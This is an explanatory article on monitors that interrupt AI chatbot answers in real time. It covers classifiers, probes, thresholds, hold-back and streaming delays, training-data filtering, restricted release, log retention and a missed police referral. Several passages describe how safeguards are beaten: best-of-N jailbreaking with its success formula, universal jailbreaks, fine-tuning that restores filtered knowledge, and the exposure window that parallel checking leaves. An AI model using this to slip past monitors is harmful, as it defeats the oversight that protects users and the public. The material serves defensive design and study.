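# Real-time interruption of AI conversations by monitoring systems

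## What it means to interrupt a live AI conversation

Real-time interruption of an AI conversation means running a second system alongside a chatbot that reads the conversation as it happens and can halt or redirect an answer before the chatbot finishes it. The chatbot is a language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The second system is called a monitor, though companies also sell it as a guardrail, safeguard or moderation layer. A live stop is an intervention in which the monitor halts or pauses an answer, or blocks the next one.

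A provider can train a model before release to refuse harmful requests, or review stored conversations afterwards and act on what it finds. A live interruption comes between the two, when the model has written only part of its answer. Most of the difficulty in building a good monitor comes from having to judge that incomplete answer.

### One token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* for developers who use its Claude models puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters, so a 2,000-character answer is about 570 tokens.

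To produce one token, the model takes in the user's prompt and everything it has written so far, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, a paper on monitors for unfinished answers, write the prompt as P and the answer as t₁, t₂, … tₙ. The choice of each token then follows the probability

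P(tᵢ | P, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

and nothing to the right of tᵢ enters into it, because at step i nothing to the right of tᵢ has been written.

Some information about the rest of an answer can exist inside the model before the model writes it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and examined the model's internal calculations before it began the second line. They found the word "rabbit" already represented there. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The researchers say their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it is unclear how much of a long answer on a serious subject is represented in advance.

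### Streaming

A service can wait until the model has finished its answer before sending anything, or it can stream the answer, showing it to the user while the model is still producing it. Waiting is the default for developers who call OpenAI's models from their own programs, according to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*. Streaming lets the user start reading a long answer instead of looking at an empty screen, so engineers closely track the "time to first token", the wait before anything appears.

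Anthropic's *Streaming messages* shows logs of what a developer's program receives. In one log, an answer about the weather arrives in pieces, beginning with "Okay", ",", " let", "'s" and " check". The pieces need not match tokens, and in another log a single piece holds most of a sentence. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can also stream, as can the model's requests to outside tools. A request to look up the weather in San Francisco arrives in fragments such as "Francisc" and "o,". No program can carry out the lookup until the request is complete, so a monitor has a little time to stop it. The monitor has less time with prose, because a person can make use of half a paragraph.

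A monitor can read an answer before it is finished, even without streaming, because the provider's computers generate the tokens one by one and can pass each to a second system. Streaming makes the monitor's verdict more urgent. If the verdict comes two seconds late, the user has already received two seconds of text that the provider would rather have withheld. The provider can avoid this through hold-back, which keeps text from the user until the monitor has checked it, but then the user has to wait.

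### Two ways to read an unfinished answer

Most monitors contain a classifier, a trained model that scores text for one property, such as help with a biological weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic built to check answers as they are generated. After each token, it uses the text so far to estimate how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the system stops the answer.

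The other approach skips the text. While a language model calculates a token it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A probe is a very small classifier that reads those numbers. In its simplest form, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set it out, the probe's score at token t is

p = σ(W·ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ stands for the activations at that token, W for a list of learned weights, and b for a learned constant. The function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to reading the model's "gut intuitions", which overstates what a weighted sum does. The sum takes very little computation because the model has already computed the activations.

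A probe is also fast because it can deliver its score while the model is producing the token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a separate classifier runs at least one step behind, since it can start its calculation only once the token exists.

With either approach, the answer is still incomplete. OpenAI warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate than whole ones. For example, a sentence that opens "If you combine these two products" could turn out to be a warning or an instruction.

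### Following one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and why.

A monitor can check the prompt before the model has written anything, so if it fires then, no text has leaked. But the monitor has only the prompt to judge, and a worried parent and a would-be poisoner might ask the same question in the same words. The provider also has to choose whether the model waits for the verdict. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting when starting the model is too costly or risky, and running the check in parallel when a quick reply matters more than the work wasted if the prompt fails the check.

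Once the model starts answering, the monitor can read the answer as it is generated. Reading the question too helps, because "Use twice as much of the second one" is harmless or alarming depending on what the second one is. One user message and the model's answer to it make up an exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call a monitor an "exchange classifier" if it first assesses the prompt alone and then reads the answer in batches of tokens, always together with the prompt.

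A finished answer is the easiest to judge because the monitor can read all of it, but this is also the most awkward time to act. Li and colleagues explain that if the service has streamed the text, the monitor can only withdraw what the user may already have read, and if the service has held the text back, the user has had to wait for both the full generation and the check. OpenAI's interface lets developers request moderation scores along with an answer, but the scores arrive only after the full output is available, so they can't trigger a stop halfway.

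The monitor can also act between turns. While the user reads or types, it has time to analyze the exchange more slowly and can block the next message if necessary. A chat application normally includes the conversation so far in each new prompt, so the monitor will see a message that triggered it again on the next turn. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* therefore tells developers to remove or reword the offending turn, or clear the history, before they continue, since the refusals will otherwise persist.

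After a conversation ends, the stored record remains. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 standard, a tier of stricter protections tied to a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, lists "real-time classifier guards" and "offline monitoring" under separate headings. Offline monitoring comes too late to interrupt the conversation, but a reviewer can read a whole session, meaning a run of exchanges in one conversation, and notice that the question about cleaners was the fourth in a row about poisonous gases.

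### A monitor's stop and a model's refusal

An answer that breaks off or turns into an apology looks much the same to the user whatever caused it, though the causes differ a good deal.

Often the model itself has written the refusal, even when it looks like an intervention from outside. The model produces "I can't help with that" token by token, like any other text, because its training made those words likely. It can do this in the middle of an answer. *Tracing the thoughts* describes a case in which a trick prompt led Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin an answer about bomb-making. With no second system involved, the model finished its sentence and only then wrote that it could not give detailed instructions. Anthropic attributes the delay to internal features that favour grammatical and consistent text, which carried the sentence to its end although the model had already detected that it should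 refuse.

When a monitor stops a response, the model does not choose where the text ends, so it can break off anywhere, including halfway through a sentence. In Anthropic's sample response for developers, the only visible text is "Hello..". The company's interface labels such a stop as coming from a classifier, whereas a refusal written by the model arrives as an ordinary answer. Streams also break because of technical faults, such as an overloaded server, which should not be counted as interventions.

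Monitors are kept separate from the model so that one can fail without the other. A prompt that misleads the model may not mislead a monitor that was trained separately. A probe is less independent because it reads the internal state of the model that the prompt has misled.

Some interventions are borderline cases. Anthropic's page about building safeguards for Claude describes "response steering", in which the company adjusts in real time how the model interprets and answers certain prompts. A classifier triggers the adjustment, but the model still writes the response. It makes sense to count this as an intervention by the monitor, because the model would have written something else without it.

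A model can also end a conversation itself. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced this ability for the company's consumer chat services, mainly as part of exploratory work on whether AI systems might have welfare that deserves protection. Anthropic instructs the model to use it as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed, or when the user asks to end the chat. It also instructs the model not to use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After the model ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

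In October 2026 the feature also became a way to enforce a rule that Anthropic had added to its usage policy against repeated, needless abuse of its models. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the model's ability to end the conversation is the main means of enforcing this rule. Like a live stop, the feature now helps a company enforce its rules, but the answering model still makes the decision, not a monitor.

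### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the monitor acts. A false alarm (false positive) is an intervention against harmless content, and a miss (false negative) is harmful content that the monitor lets through.

Imagine a monitor for chemical weapons that scores four finished answers:

| Answer | In fact | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
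|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta recipe | harmless | 0.01 | passes | passes |
| Essay on gas attacks in the First World War | harmless | 0.62 | false alarm | passes |
| Patchy production instructions | harmful | 0.71 | stopped | miss |
| Complete production instructions | harmful | 0.97 | stopped | stopped |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that the monitor stops, and the miss rate is the share of harmful answers that it lets pass. At a threshold of 0.5, the false alarm rate is one in two and the miss rate is zero. At 0.9, the false alarm rate is zero and the miss rate is one in two. A threshold of 0.65 would sort all four answers correctly, but in real traffic some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold gets everything right.

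There is no special reason to set the threshold at 0.5 either. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page that uses a spam filter as its example, advises against 0.5 when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, or when the target is rare. Both conditions hold for a monitor that looks for weapons instructions in ordinary chat.

The score of an unfinished answer can change at every token, so one brief spike may be enough to end a harmless reply. To reduce this risk, the monitor that Li and colleagues propose has a second setting, k, and stops the answer only once k tokens have each scored at or above the threshold. With a larger k, the monitor raises fewer false alarms, but it also stops harmful answers later and misses more of them.

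### What a designer trades

According to Sharma and colleagues, a monitor that a company runs on real traffic must keep computing costs tolerable, add little delay, keep streaming working and raise few false alarms. The monitor must also avoid missing what it is meant to catch, so its designer has to balance delay, false alarms, misses and computing cost.

Moving the threshold trades false alarms against misses and requires no extra computing or delay. Reducing both at once requires either a better classifier, which usually means a larger one that uses more computing, or more text to judge, which means delay. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for its guardrail software, describes two modes that handle delay differently. In the default mode, the user sees nothing until every check has finished. In the streaming mode, the checks on the answer run while it is being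 displayed, and text that breaks the rules may appear briefly before a check flags it.

Computing cost allows for more ingenuity. A designer can let a cheap classifier read everything and pass only the suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues, in their study of re-used computation, write the cost of such a pair as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the fraction of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. Their illustrative figures put a probe at 0.1% of the cost of running the main model and a large separate classifier at 25%. If one harmless exchange in ten goes on to the second stage, the pair costs 0.1% + 2.5%, or 2.6%. The saving has its price in the other quantities. The exchanges that go on to the second stage take longer, and a harmful exchange that the cheap classifier scores as safe never reaches the better one.

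## Choosing between prevention before release, a live stop and later review

Before building a monitor, a provider should ask whether the harm it worries about calls for a live stop. It may do better to review conversations later, or to prevent the harm before release by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse or limiting who may use it. Large providers use all three approaches together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safety training, classifiers that can stop an answer during generation, and automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across many conversations. Which approach a provider should rely on most depends on the harm.

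### What to ask about a harm

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the harm. Once someone has read a working recipe for a nerve agent, closing their account doesn't remove what they learned, so the provider has to act before the text reaches them. With spam, a provider can close the account a day late and still prevent most of the damage.

The choice also depends on how much a checker has to read before the harm shows. A checker can recognize a request for the nerve agent from one exchange, but a friendly email about an investment opportunity looks harmless until the checker sees two hundred copies addressed to different pensioners.

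The time available to respond depends on the harm. Investigators can spend a week examining a suspected fraud ring, though the delay does its victims some harm, but a person who writes that they have just taken an overdose needs a useful reply within seconds.

Mistakes at each stage affect different people. If a developer filters the wrong documents out of the training data, every user gets a model that knows less biology, and the developer can't easily restore that knowledge without more training. If a monitor wrongly stops an answer, only the user who asked for it loses it. If a reviewer wrongly calls the police, officers may turn up at the home of someone who was writing a crime novel.

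Finally, the controls differ in how much user data they require. Filtering requires none. A live monitor needs the current conversation but doesn't have to store it afterwards. Later review requires stored conversations.

| | Prevention before release | Live stop | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before anyone uses the model | During the exchange | Hours to months afterwards |
| Best suited to | Irreversible harm that depends on specialised knowledge or ability | Irreversible or urgent harm that shows in one exchange | Harm that shows only across many exchanges |
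| Cost of a mistake | Everyone loses knowledge, or many lose access | One user loses an answer | A user loses an account or meets the police |
| User data it needs | None | The current conversation | Stored conversations |
| Blind spot | Information that arrives after training; misuse by people with access | Harm spread over sessions or accounts | The first harm, which has already happened |

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

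If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious, no prompt can retrieve the method from its memory. This is the best argument for filtering training data, and it is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. People who run such a model on their own computers can leave out the monitor, and the developer never receives their conversations, so it can neither stop them live nor review them later.

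*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the filtering of training data on a fairly large scale. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with some bearing on weapons. A program then searched the training data for those terms and sent any document with at least two of them to a small classifier, which decided whether to drop it. Nearly 92% of documents never needed the classifier, so it used less than 1% of the computing that training took. Putting a monitor that needs little computing in front of one that needs more saves computing in the same way.

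The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest filtering, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

The team tested what the models didn't know with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that relates to weapons but is fairly harmless in itself. Because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and built a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the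 unfiltered model.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of text. They used about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models remained resistant to relearning it. By contrast, attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

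O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They hope the scarcity of good data will be the obstacle instead, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

In a later paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a few instructive sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both methods worked better as the models grew. The filtered models also learned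 to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which addresses the common worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the filtered-out documents. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make a model of about one billion parameters predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone.

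The twentyfold gain is impressive, but two million tokens is only roughly the length of a few hundred journal articles, and 0.10 million is perhaps fifteen. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though the models, subjects and tests all differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which may recover sooner than its ability to answer hard questions. When the attack ended, their suppressed model was still worse on medical questions than the model that had only been filtered. I would not use any of these numbers to estimate how many tokens an attack on a real product would need.

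Filtering also fails in some ways that better filters won't fix. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then answered well, so a chatbot that can search the web may find what its developer filtered out. Circuit breaking helped, and combining it with filtering worked better than either alone. But an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text beat every defence in the study.

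Filtering training data also seems to work less well for narrower behaviours than for broad fields of knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model can insult someone without the kind of particular facts it would need to explain how to culture a virus. Filtering is also difficult when knowledge is both useful and dangerous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the choice between keeping some dangerous text and losing text that makes the model generally capable. The paper proposes concentrating the unwanted knowledge in one part of the model and erasing that part after training, which works better than filtering when documents are mislabelled. The developer must still decide what counts as unwanted, which is especially hard in computer security because repairing a flaw requires understanding how an attacker would use it.

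### Keeping a capable model from most users

Anthropic faced that difficulty in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the *System Card* (2026), the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them, without human help. Removing the ability would have made the model useless to defenders. Anthropic instead withheld the model from general release and offered it to selected partners, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, did not require these restrictions.

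Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* presents the programme as a head start for defenders. The programme began with partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and by June it was growing to around 200 organisations (9to5Mac, 2026). Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of these partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

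Restricted release is attractive because nobody has to guess a user's intentions from their words. A security engineer may write an attack program to prove that a flaw is real, and a monitor that checks only the program can't easily distinguish the engineer from a criminal. Anthropic still ran probes on its partners' use, covering prohibited work such as developing computer worms, riskier dual-use work such as writing exploits, and everyday tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities. But it didn't let the probes block any exchanges, because the partners had legitimate reasons to do things that would look alarming from other users.

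Restricting access keeps the model from everyone outside the programme, including hospitals and small firms that could use the help. It also does nothing about a person who gets in. Fortune (2026), relying on Bloomberg's reporting, described one such group, which had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model using leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group had reportedly not used it for attacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. But Anthropic had based its lighter monitoring on the assumption that it knew who was using the model, so a failure to restrict access also made the monitoring less effective.

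In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same capability class, to the general public. By then the company judged its live classifiers strong enough. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, they trigger a switch to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Restricted release had given the company about two months to build a live control. Restricted release seems best suited to temporary use like this, or to the few abilities that a provider would give only to vetted users.

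### What a live stop adds

A live stop lets a provider release a model with its knowledge intact and withhold only particular answers. At least in principle, a virologist can still ask about most viruses and a student can still ask how vaccines work. The monitor can also catch dangerous text that the model found on the web, because it checks the answer whatever its source. The provider can replace a bad monitor, while a developer who has filtered out too much training data must go back to training.

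In practice, safe and dangerous answers are hard to tell apart, and providers may restrict some safe ones too. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it stopped trusting that approach and arranged a handover for most requests about biology and chemistry, accepting that many of them would be harmless. More than 95% of sessions involved no handover. This control is much blunter than the ideal one, but users still get an answer, and Anthropic says it hopes to narrow the restriction.

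The main weakness is that an attacker can keep trying. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, and a "universal jailbreak" is one that works on many different requests. Anthropic offered outside participants a reward for finding a universal jailbreak, and none found one in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out such attacks completely, and it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it notices them before anyone can use them widely. Noticing a slow attack requires looking at more than one exchange.

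### Reading many requests together

One attack of this kind, "best-of-N jailbreaking", consists of sending the same forbidden request in hundreds of slightly different forms. Suppose each form has a small chance p of slipping past the monitor, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so they are not fully independent and the true figure may be lower. Even so, an attacker who automates repeated attempts can get past a monitor that is right 99% of the time.

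Any reviewer who saw the same 300 requests side by side would know what was going on. A live monitor with access to earlier attempts could block the account, but the provider would have to store those attempts, at least for a while.

This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on June 9, 2026. It requires the company to keep prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days so that classifiers can compare many requests. Anthropic wants to find repeated jailbreak attempts, state espionage, and campaigns to steal data and extort its owners. An attacker can spread such work over many sessions, and each request may look like routine programming.

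The rule changed little for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. It affected businesses with "zero data retention", which means the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic tried to reassure these businesses by allowing human access only in cases such as when an automated system flagged a conversation, recording every access in a log that reviewers could not alter, and deleting nearly everything after 30 days. It also promised not to train models on the stored data.

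Many businesses still could not accept the data retention requirement. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use by its own staff. So the companies with the most sensitive work stayed away from the monitored product, though they quite possibly had the most to gain from good monitoring.

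OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem but proposed a different solution. It told Axios that risks often emerge over time and not in a single prompt and response (*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previews a system that compares related interactions while the text stays on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a suspected problem. They can act on that information, and a customer who disagrees can choose to show them the conversation.

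Anthropic changed course in September, announcing in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that businesses could keep the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's automated systems searched them for misuse. It planned to phase this in from the autumn, and in the meantime let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the text. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now has to provide staff to handle the alerts.

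Sending warnings to the customer should work well when a thief has stolen an employee's login, since the employer wants to know and can check what the employee was doing. It seems to work poorly when the customer is the problem, because a front company for a criminal group would receive the warnings about its own behaviour. Choosing customers carefully reduces this risk, and OpenAI's version handles it somewhat better because the provider also gets a signal. But OpenAI's staff then have to decide whether to suspend a business based on a category and a severity score.

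Thirty days of retention should be long enough to review a burst of jailbreak attempts, but a fraudster may spend months winning a victim's trust, and the first weeks of the conversation will be deleted before the fraudster asks for money. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for longer, but this helps only if something early on looked suspicious enough to flag.

### When review found the user: Tumbler Ridge

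Finding a dangerous user helps only if someone then responds appropriately. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral.

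TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) describes conversations about gun violence that alarmed OpenAI staff. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

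The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed the attacker's second account. The company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public.

There is a serious argument for setting a high threshold for police referrals. If only one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users wrote something equally alarming, that would mean thousands of people, very few of whom would ever attack anyone. OpenAI has also argued that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrive unannounced, in a statement quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company. People who fear a police visit may also stop telling anyone, including a chatbot, about violent thoughts.

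I find the case against the old threshold stronger. Under it, OpenAI would effectively consider a referral only if users revealed a plan and showed signs that they would soon carry it out, and there is no reason to expect a would-be attacker to do that. OpenAI came to much the same view. O'Leary wrote in her letter that the company no longer expects a user to discuss the target, means and timing before it will consider a referral. It now asks experts in mental health and behaviour to help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but it would have given the police a chance to find out more.

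The police could have combined the conversations with other evidence, which a reviewer at a chatbot company usually can't do. Roblox, an online gaming platform, also banned an account belonging to the attacker over a virtual shooting spree, according to SeekYourSounds, and the attacker had posted elsewhere about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters. Any one of these might look like bravado or a cry for help, but together they look much worse.

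In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI promised a direct contact for the police, better detection of banned users who return, periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems, and referrals to local help for users in distress. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* reports that ministers had asked for the police contact two days earlier, at a meeting in Ottawa they called "disappointing". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user, rather than each company setting its own. He called the apology that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made to Tumbler Ridge in April necessary but "grossly insufficient".

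A live stop would probably have changed little, because the danger lay in what the user might do, and cutting off an answer would not have affected that. It might have hidden the problem if OpenAI had considered the case closed each time it stopped an answer. The ban had a similar drawback, because it ended the conversations through which the company had learned of the danger. A provider that relies on review should therefore decide in advance who receives a warning, what they may do besides closing the account, and who checks whether the user has returned.

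### Applying the choice to four harms

**Weapons instructions** need a live stop that holds back text until the monitor has checked it, because a single answer may be enough to cause irreversible harm. Filtering the training data gives some protection if the monitor fails, and is the main option for an open-weight model. Later review should be used to find people who keep trying the same request or split it into innocent-looking pieces.

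Fraud that runs for months has to be caught mainly through later review. A live monitor can stop a blatant scam message, but most of a fraudster's requests will resemble ordinary business writing, and no developer could remove a model's ability to write a persuasive email before release. Dataconomy writes that OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to examine chats, and that the company has reported disrupting more than 40 networks. This suggests review can work, although we don't know how many networks escaped. The provider has to keep some record for as long as the fraud may last, and a short note of each warning sign would be less intrusive than the full conversations.

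**A leaked phone number** is a better target for prevention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal information from the training data, along with duplicate text, which a model is more likely to memorise. OpenAI also trains its models to decline some requests for data about individuals, even when the data is public. Neither measure reliably covers a number that the model finds through a web search, so a live check is still worthwhile. A simple program can spot the digits in a sentence held back for checking, but it can't tell a private number from one that a plumber advertises. Later review can't hide the number from the first reader, but it can prevent further leaks.

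A suicidal user needs an immediate response, and stopping the conversation without offering help could leave them alone in a crisis. It is better for a live system to change the reply or bring in human help. Before release, the developer can train the model to respond well to suicidal users. Later review may reveal that a user's condition has worsened over several weeks, but it should not be relied on to protect someone in immediate danger.

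| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | What reveals it? | Time to act | Main control | Supporting controls | Data to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | No | Usually one exchange | Before the text appears | Live stop with hold-back | Filtering; review of repeated attempts | Recent requests, to link attempts |
| Months-long fraud | Partly; money is hard to recover | A pattern across sessions or accounts | Days, sooner if money is moving | Later review | Live stop for blatant scams | Warning signs, for months |
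| Leaked phone number | Not once someone has read it | One exchange | Before the number appears | Filtering and refusal training | Live check, especially with web search; correction after a complaint | Little beyond the complaint |
| Suicidal user | A death, never | One message, or a decline over weeks | Seconds | Live intervention that offers help | Training before release; review for gradual decline | Enough recent context to notice a decline |

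## Placing the check and limiting the delay

A monitor needs time to reach a verdict, so the provider has to decide what the user sees in the meantime. There are four common ways to arrange the check.

### Four arrangements

The most cautious arrangement is to check the whole answer before showing any of it. The model finishes the answer, the monitor reads it, and the provider sends or replaces it. If the monitor judges correctly, no prohibited text reaches the user. But a model that writes 80 tokens a second needs about seven seconds for a 2,000-character answer, and the check adds to that. The delay matters a good deal to someone watching an empty screen, but hardly at all for a one-line reply or a report that a program generates overnight.

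With chunked hold-back, the software collects a chunk of perhaps 50 tokens and sends it to the monitor while the model writes the next chunk. If the chunk passes, the user sees it. If it fails, the software discards it and ends the answer, but the user has already read the earlier chunks. Hold-back ensures that the monitor has passed every word on the screen, but the monitor may pass a chunk before later text shows that it is harmful. For example, an answer might open with a paragraph of ordinary chemistry that becomes recognizable as the first step of a harmful recipe only two paragraphs later.

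In parallel checking, the software sends each token to the user and a copy to the monitor, so the user notices no delay. When the monitor fires, the software ends the stream, and the user keeps the text that has already arrived.

A provider can also show text immediately but pause the stream if a signal that takes little compute, such as a probe's score, passes a threshold. The software then sends the text to a slower, more accurate monitor, and the stream resumes or ends depending on the result. Most users never notice this check because their conversations seldom trigger it.

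### Calculating the delay and the exposure

Suppose a model generates 80 tokens a second and a monitor checks them in chunks of 50, taking 0.2 seconds per chunk. Under chunked hold-back, the first chunk takes 50/80 = 0.625 seconds to fill and 0.2 seconds to check, so the first text appears after about 0.8 seconds.

Under parallel checking, the worst case occurs when harmful text begins at the start of a chunk. By the time the chunk is full, the user has received 50 harmful tokens, and the model writes 16 more during the check. The user can therefore receive up to 66 harmful tokens before the stream ends, or about 230 characters, which is enough for two sentences of instructions.

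If r is the model's speed in tokens per second, c the chunk size and s the time for one check, then

delay under hold-back = c/r + s

exposure under parallel checking = c + r × s

The exposure is the delay multiplied by the speed. Both arrangements take 0.825 seconds, and the provider chooses whether the user spends that time waiting or reading. The table below holds the check at 0.2 seconds and varies the rest.

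| Chunk (tokens) | Model speed (tokens per second) | Delay before first text under hold-back | Greatest exposure under parallel checking | Checks for an 800-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0.33 s | 26 tokens | 80 |
| 50 | 80 | 0.83 s | 66 tokens | 16 |
| 200 | 80 | 2.70 s | 216 tokens | 4 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.70 s | 54 tokens | 16 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.45 s | 90 tokens | 16 |

Larger chunks increase both the delay from hold-back and the exposure from parallel checking, though they need fewer checks and give the monitor more text to judge. A faster model shortens the delay but increases the exposure, so a provider that chose parallel checking for a slow model should reconsider that choice when it switches to a faster one.

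A monitor that checks very small chunks one at a time also falls further behind with each chunk. A ten-token chunk takes 0.125 seconds to write and 0.2 seconds to check, so the monitor finishes checking an 800-token answer about six seconds after the model finishes writing it. The provider can run several checks at once, but then it pays for more computing.

Small chunks may also make the monitor reread a lot of text, because it needs the earlier text to make sense of the latest ten tokens. If it starts from the beginning of the answer each time, it reads 6,800 tokens to check an 800-token answer in chunks of 50, and 32,400 tokens in chunks of ten. The provider can avoid most of this rereading by storing the monitor's calculations for the earlier text, and probes also avoid it.

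The figure of 66 tokens applies if the monitor detects the harm in the first chunk that contains it. If it needs one more chunk, the exposure rises to 116 tokens.

Under hold-back, users notice the delay mostly at the start. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through about seven tokens a second, so the model is soon far ahead. A provider can therefore start with a small chunk and make later ones larger. With chunks of 16, 50 and then 200 tokens, the first text appears after 0.4 seconds. The third chunk is ready after 3.5 seconds, but the reader needs about ten seconds to finish the first two. Someone waiting to copy the complete answer waits only 0.2 seconds longer, the time it takes to check the last chunk.

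I think providers should use hold-back for ordinary prose unless they have a particular reason to choose parallel checking. The case for hold-back is weaker when the check is slow. A monitor that spends two seconds reasoning about each chunk would delay the first text by 2.6 seconds and then fall steadily further behind.

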